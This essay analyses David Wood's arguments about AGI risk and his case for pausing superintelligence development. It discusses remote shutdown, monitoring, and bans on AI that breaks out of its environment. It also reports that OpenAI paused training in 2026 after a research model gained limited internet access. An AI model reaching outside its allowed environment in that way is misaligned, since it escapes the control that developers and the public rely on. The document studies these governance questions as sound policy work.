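Wood blames part of the public's lack of interest in AGI on people who believe in it. In *Vital Foresight* he introduced the "Singularity Shadow", a set of confusions and wishful thinking that discredits the subject. He describes seven overlapping parts in Transpolitica's *The Singularity Shadow*:

- Timescale determinism is confidence that AGI will arrive by a particular date, such as 2045.
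- Outcome determinism is certainty that the result will be wonderful, or that it will be terrible.
- Hyping means overselling particular methods, companies or people.
- Risk complacency means playing down the dangers, often in the hope that AGI will arrive in time to cure the diseases of old age.
- Term overloading is the use of "Singularity" for several different ideas, including exponential progress and conscious machines.
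- Anti-regulation fundamentalism is the belief that government rules for AI almost always do more harm than good.
- Preoccupation means neglecting problems such as climate change because AGI will dwarf or solve them.

Both enthusiasts and critics can make the mistake of judging the predicted date of 2045 by hardware alone. An enthusiast assumes that AGI will follow once computers have enough processing power to match a brain. Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, then seems to give the date. A critic notices that chipmakers are struggling to keep up that pace and concludes that AGI is a fantasy. But better software could bring AGI sooner, and a war or an economic collapse could delay it. In 2022 Wood thought it reasonable to put the chance of AGI at around 10 per cent by 2030 and 50 per cent by 2050.

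Wood's warning about risk complacency applies to his own allies, since he campaigns for longer lives alongside people who are impatient for cures. He has kept the word "Singularity" despite the confusion around it. In *Against Contractionism*, published in Mindplex, he called the existence of such shadows "undeniable, and unfortunate", but thought the messages behind the words too important to abandon.

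The Shadow explains why a sensible person might dismiss AGI after hearing bad arguments for it, but it gives no reason to believe that AGI is coming. Wood also risks seeing every sceptic as someone put off by enthusiasts, when some have objections of their own.

### The dispute with Adam Becker

Adam Becker, a science journalist who trained as an astrophysicist, wrote *More Everything Forever* (2025). In a Rolling Stone interview quoted in Balloon Juice's *Late Night Open Thread* (2025), he described moving to Silicon Valley from academic science, where researchers have to doubt themselves. He found people who called their culture scientific but took many of their ideas from science fiction. On the podcast Keen On America, he accepted that large language models have some value, but said that people overhyped their capabilities and that apocalyptic fears of superintelligence were fantasies.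 He wanted technology billionaires to address real problems such as climate change. *More Everything Forever, MORE MORE MORE!*, the introduction to another interview with him, describes his target as extending beyond AI to an ideology of "technological salvation" that also includes space colonies and uploading minds.

Wood (2025), in *The most dangerous book about AI ever written*, gave Becker "three cheers" for his criticism of technology leaders who overestimate their own abilities. Both men are interested in the meaning of quantum mechanics, the subject of Becker's first book, and alarmed by climate change. But Wood objected furiously to Becker calling AI superintelligence "imaginary", and accused him of attacking "strawmen".

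By Wood's account, Becker assumes that engineers would have to understand the human brain and copy it in minute detail to build a superintelligence. They are far from doing so, partly because individual neurons seem to perform complicated computations of their own. Wood replies that developers now "grow" AI systems by training them, and that the systems gain abilities nobody specified in detail. He argues that an AI's power comes from its capacity to observe, predict, plan and learn from the results, whether or not it works like a brain. This is Wood's best point. Developers built today's language models without a map of the brain, so the difficulty of making one does not show that superintelligence is impossible.

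Becker also argues that intelligence is not a single quantity that a machine could have more of. Wood answers with a story about chimpanzees who notice that humans do not beat them at everything, and conclude that they will always control their own future. The story shows that one species can dominate another without surpassing it on a single scale of intelligence, but not that AI will acquire the right mixture of abilities to do so. Becker's objection is stronger against Wood's 2022 definition of superintelligence, as AI that exceeds humans in "all fields of mental reasoning", than against his argument about danger.

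Becker points out that exponential trends such as Moore's Law slow down and stop. Wood says the shape of the curve does not matter as long as more progress is possible, and he lists new chips, synthetic training data and new designs as ways to achieve it. He is right that progress can continue after a trend slows, but this does not show how far it will go.

"Strawmen" is too strong a word for these arguments. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose failed predictions Becker criticises, did use hardware trends and comparisons with the brain to forecast AGI, and Wood himself had put that reasoning in the Singularity Shadow. Becker's criticism works against Kurzweil, but Becker needs a further argument to dismiss the danger altogether, and Wood is right to ask for one.

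Wood also complains that Becker dismisses Elon Musk's fears about AI because Musk is naive about settling Mars. The complaint is fair, but Wood does something similar when he attributes the book's popularity to readers' "psychological hunger" to scorn the rich. He is more persuasive when he says that Becker treats experts' disagreement about the chance of disaster as a reason not to worry, much as climate deniers treat disagreements between forecasts. Not knowing where a dangerous threshold lies is a reason to be more careful.

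The threshold that worries Wood most is AI becoming able to improve the design of later AI, because he expects this to bring "huge new uncertainty". For the same reason, he thinks the exact pace of progress before then matters little.

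## From governing AGI to pausing it

In 2022, Wood doubted that a ban on AGI research was practical. He now wants the world to stop building more powerful AI models until people know how to make them safe.

### Four choices

On 6 November 2024, as Donald Trump won back the American presidency, Wood (2024) argued in *A bump on the road* that AI safety campaigners still had the same task of persuading the world's leaders that nobody would gain from an uncontrollable AI. Any agreement would have to start with the United States and China, because promises from countries without the computing resources to build such a system would achieve little.

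Eleven days later, on dw2, he compared four policies towards artificial superintelligence (ASI), by which he means AI that outperforms the collective abilities of all humanity:

1. Be careful with ASI: many organisations carry on, but pay much more attention to safety.
2. Restrict ASI: only one organisation in the world may try to build it.
3. Pause ASI: nobody may take certain specified steps towards it until people know how to make it safe.
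4. Pause all new AI: nobody may make any major improvement to AI until it is clear that the improvement won't lead to ASI.

Wood chose the third option. He thought that organisations in a race would cut corners however often others urged them to be careful, and that a single official project could still lose control of what it built. He thought a pause on all new AI would be harder to agree on, because countries would sign only if they expected "passive" AI, which answers questions but has no aims of its own, to keep improving and bring them cheap energy and better healthcare. He wanted the agreement to allow for a later change of policy. If scientists remained unable to predict what a new AI system could do, the world might have to move to the fourth option. If they became good at predicting this, it might move to the second.

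In *Choose coordination not chaos* (April 2025), Wood suggested that governments start with a small agreement, such as a promise not to let AI control the launch of nuclear weapons, and add to it as they came to trust one another. The places with the most powerful AI developers would all have to agree. He thought the G7, China, India and a few others, such as Brazil, would be enough to put economic pressure on countries that refused. He also wanted public ratings of how well companies and countries kept to the agreed principles, so that others could shun those with poor scores. When looking for a campaign slogan, he had rejected "Pause AI" as "too negative".

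### The Millennium Project and the United Nations

Meanwhile Wood was working on AGI governance with the Millennium Project, a futures research network with 70 branches worldwide. He was on the team that drafted 22 questions about how to govern the arrival of AGI, and conducted some of the interviews based on them. Jerome Glenn, the network's executive director, used the answers in his book *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). It draws on 55 experts from the United States, China, Britain, Canada, the European Union and Russia. Another 229 people answered a "Real-Time Delphi", an online survey in which participants can see one another's answers and revise their own.

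Glenn also chaired a panel of nine experts for the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a body of former presidents. The other members included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Wood did not sit on the panel, but he publicised its report on 29 May 2025. The panel warned that AGI might arrive within the decade, and that countries and companies were putting speed ahead of security. It asked the General Assembly to consider four measures:

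- an observatory to track progress towards AGI and give early warnings
- an international system for certifying AGI as secure and trustworthy
- a UN convention with "red lines" that developers may not cross
- a study of whether the UN needs an AGI agency, perhaps resembling its nuclear watchdog

Wood urged readers to press their foreign ministries to put the subject on the Assembly's timetable, though he said he doubted it would ever get enough attention there.

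### The change of priority

On 25 August 2025, in a review of Glenn's book, Wood wrote that his views had evolved. He now thought the biggest priority was to pause any new type of AI "that could spark the existence of self-improving AGI", rather than to work out how to govern AGI as it came into existence. He wrote that the pause would have to last until the world could be highly confident of getting a "beneficial general intelligence" (BGI) and not a "catastrophic general intelligence" (CGI).

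Wood had already chosen "Pause ASI" in 2024, so this was a change in his priorities rather than a sudden conversion. He did not give up on governance, because a pause needs inspectors, treaties and penalties just as supervised development does. Supervised development lets companies build AGI while regulators watch and have to keep up, whereas a pause prohibits anyone from building it until the safety case is convincing. Wood listed the weaknesses of both in a table. Governance might be too slow or fragmented, while a pause would tempt "rogue" developers to defect and might turn into "indefinite paralysis".

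He also published rough probabilities, including a chance of about two in three that the world "will come to its senses" and pause the rush to AGI. He gave only a one in twelve chance that life in 2045 would be relatively unchanged, since he expects some kind of huge disruption. He thinks a pause would make catastrophe much less likely, though still possible, and would make the good outcome, sustainable superabundance, much more likely. In his view, AI "only modestly more capable" than the systems of 2025 would be enough to reach that outcome.

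Wood called these numbers "ballpark estimates". The two-in-three estimate is especially hard to assess because he did not say when the pause would start, or whether one that collapsed after a year would count. It is also surprisingly high for something he described in the same post as probably "humanity's hardest task over our long history".

### Five steps, and the objections

Wood thinks five things have to happen to bring about a pause:

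1. Campaigners show beyond denial that superintelligent AI could cause a catastrophe within decades or even years.
2. Governments identify the bottlenecks where they can most easily apply limits, such as large clusters of AI chips and the few companies whose services are essential to making the best chips.
3. Independent monitors and auditors check that everyone complies, and developers install tamperproof means of shutting systems down remotely.
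4. Advocates explain how people can get the benefits they hope for from superintelligence more safely under these controls than through a race.
5. Countries start with simple agreements among a few signatories and strengthen them as public understanding grows.

Readers on social media were much less hopeful. One put the chance of a pause at 0.01, and another called it "actually impossible". A third said that some AI developers were ungovernable, so a pause could never be global. Wood replied that no organisation is ungovernable if the public or its politicians care enough, and pointed out that powerful companies in China and the United States obey their governments' controls. Small laboratories would be harder to police, but they are less likely to have the computing power to reach a dangerous new level first. That answer is reasonable for the near future, but it gets weaker the longer a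 pause lasts, because cheaper chips and better methods would let more people reach the same capability. Wood had considered this problem in 2024 and hoped that AI designed for monitoring would improve at least as fast.

Bill Trowbridge asked how anybody could tell "better AI" from AGI. If the line is hard to draw, he wrote, developers will probably keep making better AI until it becomes AGI. Wood answered that people don't give up just because a problem is hard, and recommended *A Narrow Path*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI. The plan partly avoids the need to define AGI, because it bans particular abilities and practices. Developers could not build an AI that can break out of its environment, or use AI to improve other AI at machine speed. They would need licences for training and for large amounts of computing power, and a valid safety justification before they released anything.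 These rules are easier to write than a definition of AGI, but they still need thresholds. Programmers already use AI to help build AI, so a regulator would have to decide how much of that help to allow.

Wood uses the Cold War as evidence that rivals can change course. In the early 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union were building ever more dangerous nuclear weapons. Scientists then warned that smoke from burning cities could darken and cool the planet, causing a "nuclear winter" that would ruin the attacker too. Wood argues that this warning helped change leaders' attitudes on both sides.

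The precedent shows that a shared fear can lead enemies to negotiate. But inspectors could count missiles, and only two governments had to agree on the main cuts. Nuclear warheads also had no civilian use, whereas people expect AI to produce medicines and profits. And the two powers reduced their arsenals without abolishing them. In September 2026, Wood put nuclear weapons first in a list of the world's dangers.

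### What happened in 2026

OpenAI, one of the leading AI companies, has paused some of its work twice. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026) that the company was pausing some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, for two weeks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, in the training and evaluation of the company's most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company has since cut frontier training off from the live internet and can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

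So a leading company can halt its most advanced work at short notice, and the shutdown mechanism resembles part of Wood's third step. But OpenAI stopped to repair its own security, decided for itself when to restart, and controls that mechanism, and its competitors were not required to stop.

Governments moved a little in Wood's direction. In September the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In an interview recorded in July and summarised by Di Berardo (2026) in *Navigating the AGI transition and the rise of the Synthetic Society*, Glenn had already spoken of quiet moves towards a "G2" agreement between the two countries, and of a closing window in which to act. In November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump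 and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. This is close to the small first agreement Wood had proposed in April 2025, but Voice of America noted that the agreement Bessent described appeared in no written statement after the talks.

Trump then told foreign leaders on 19 November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported. Wood's pause would require very robust regulation, and he has always said that it cannot work without the United States. The commenters who thought a pause impossible were too confident, since the two essential governments are at least talking. But Wood's estimate of two in three looks much too high while the United States rejects the regulation needed to enforce a pause.

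### Tool AI and the clean-energy analogy

Wood has added three arguments since August 2025, all meant to win support for a pause. He made the first in November 2025, after a conference in Istanbul. If people hear only "pause" or "sacrifice", he wrote, "our brains are likely to rebel", especially if they are counting on AI to cure aging. He argued that campaigners should therefore offer a different kind of advanced AI that could deliver the same benefits.

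One candidate is "Scientist AI", Bengio's term for a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals of its own. Another is the "Tool AI" favoured by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. A tool can be very strong in one or two of these without having all three. A program that designs drugs better than any chemist, but does nothing else and waits for instructions, is intelligent without being general or autonomous. Aguirre would use legal limits on computing power to stop developers from combining all three, and would make them strictly liable for harm if they came close.

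Wood compares the move to safer AI with the move to clean energy. Campaigners once had to ask people to give up cheap fossil fuels for the sake of the climate, and many responded by looking for faults in the science. When clean energy became cheaper, people could switch out of self-interest. He hopes developers will likewise "happily transition" to safer AI once it proves its worth.

The analogy works best for people who want what AI produces. A patient doesn't care whether an autonomous agent or a tool found the cure, just as a kettle boils equally well on solar or coal power. But some buyers want autonomy. Aguirre says that the big technology companies see AGI as a way to replace human workers, and a tool that needs a human operator cannot fully do that. For those companies Tool AI is an inferior product, so governments would have to restrict AGI, which is the hard political task the analogy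 was supposed to make easier.

Wood had faced related objections in March 2024, when he proposed avoiding AI with "autonomous will" and "fully general reasoning". Critics told him that such limited systems would be worse at solving humanity's problems, that the dangerous features would emerge anyway, and that it would be wrong to deny future AIs sentience. Wood answered the last point by arguing that nobody has a duty to create beings who do not yet exist. He left the other two for later, though the case for Tool AI depends on answering them. In 2025 he conceded that the comparison with energy was "somewhat too simple", that powerful interests would resist, and that the line between safe and dangerous AI was hard to draw.

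### The Oligarch Control Problem

Wood's second argument concerns the owners of AGI. dw2's *The Oligarch Control Problem* (2025), a set of bullet points posted on 23 December, distinguishes two ways most people could lose power. In an "economic singularity", AGI does almost every job better than humans, so most people have no economic value and depend on its owners. In a "technological singularity", ASI makes all the important decisions, and even the owners lose control.

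AGI might produce enough for everybody, but Wood doubts that its owners would share it. Each would put its own security first for fear of an attack from the others, particularly if the next advance could give one of them a brief lead. He stresses that they "needn't be particularly bad people", because the danger comes from their incentives. He expects rival ASIs to behave the same way for the same reasons. In both cases, he argues, people have to act beforehand, because they will have no leverage afterwards.

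This strengthens the case for a pause in one respect. Many people would support going ahead if engineers could make AI reliably obedient, but an obedient AGI would still give its owner enormous power. The comparison between owners and machines is less convincing, because owners live in countries with courts, taxes and police, and could lose their advantage if competitors caught up quickly. Wood assumes that these checks will fail, but his bullet points don't explain when or how.

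A pause could also create the problem it is meant to prevent. Whoever enforces it would need to monitor computing around the world, and the companies already ahead might keep their lead while it lasted. Wood addressed the first risk in October 2023, when he described AI policy as a dilemma between unconstrained AI and "unconstrained human autocrats". He proposed that the state restrain dangerous developers while courts, the press and opposition parties restrain the state. A pause would need the same safeguards internationally, where such institutions are weakest.

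### Aging, mice and the hurry to build AI

In February 2026 Wood proposed his third and most unusual argument, that people tolerate more risk from AI when they think aging is hopeless, and that real progress against aging would make them more careful. He often hears people say that although superintelligent AI might kill everyone, aging certainly will unless AI helps to defeat it. The figure he uses is about 100,000 deaths from aging a day. He wants to show these people that biologists can make progress against aging with the AI they already have.

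He hopes to do this through the Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation (LEVF), where he is part-time executive director. Its experiments aim at "robust mouse rejuvenation". Researchers take ordinary mice aged 18 months, which would live to about 30 months on average, and try to at least double the time they have left. Success would mean an average lifespan of about 42 months, with a similar doubling for the longest-lived tenth. Wood compares this to treating 50-year-olds who would normally live to 80 so that they live to 110 on average.

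The first trial ran from 2023 to 2025 and combined four treatments, each intended to repair a different kind of damage in the body. Wood reports that their effects added up but fell short of the target. The second trial, which was in a pilot phase in February 2026, is to use eight, probably repeating each one during a mouse's life. It should show which treatments counteract each other. Wood thinks a later trial is more likely than this one to reach the target by the end of 2030.

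The evidence for his hypothesis about AI is thin. He relies on conversations in which people give aging as a reason to hurry, and he acknowledges that profit, geopolitics and prestige also drive developers. He cites no survey showing how many people in AI companies think this way, or whether good news about mice would change their minds. Researchers could begin to find out by telling some participants about a promising trial and comparing how much AI risk they accept with how much a control group accepts. Even a clear result would not show that the companies would slow down. The news could also have the opposite effect, since people who saw today's AI help to extend life might want stronger AI sooner.

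A successful mouse trial at the end of 2030 could also come too late to influence humanity's decisive choices about AI, which Wood expects to begin around 2029, perhaps earlier. Treatments for people would take longer still. In September 2024 Wood posted an AI-written summary of one of his essays and called the summary "pretty good". It put the chance of medicine being able to reverse human aging by 2040 at between 25 and 50 per cent.

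Wood also has an interest in the conclusion. He ends his article's main argument by directing readers, and any wealthy people they know, to the foundation's donation page. He openly discloses his position at the foundation, as his later ethical principles would require, but readers still have only his word that mouse research would make AI safer. The experiments may well deserve money for what they could reveal about aging. He presents them as an addition to AI regulation and "selective AI pauses", and does not ask anyone to move funds away from those.

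### October and November 2026

Wood has continued to work on governance while campaigning for a pause. On 12 October he promoted a new Millennium Project survey on how AGI could strengthen social cohesion by 2035. Bruce Lloyd, a long-time supporter of the project, asked why it consulted only humans. He also sent Wood slides that an AI tool had compiled from the answers of ten AI models. Wood published the slides and invited readers to study them before giving their own opinions.

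On 6 November he discussed AI safety on a podcast with a colleague from the IEET. In *Technoprog AI Safety*, Rossi MacDermant (2026) introduces the conversation as partly about other ways of developing AI that could deliver many of the promised benefits without the exceptional risks.

On 23 November, *2026 in memes* (Wood, 2026) collected the images Wood had made that year to spread his ideas. He wrote that futurists too often end up like Cassandra, whose warnings nobody believed, and should try to be like Archimedes, who wanted a lever long enough to move the world. He called a global pause on new frontier AI models "the only reliable route" to a flourishing future. Taken literally, this goes further than the pause he chose in 2024, which allowed AI to keep improving as long as developers avoided certain steps towards ASI. A halt to all new frontier models is much closer to the fourth option,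 which he had thought would be harder to sell.
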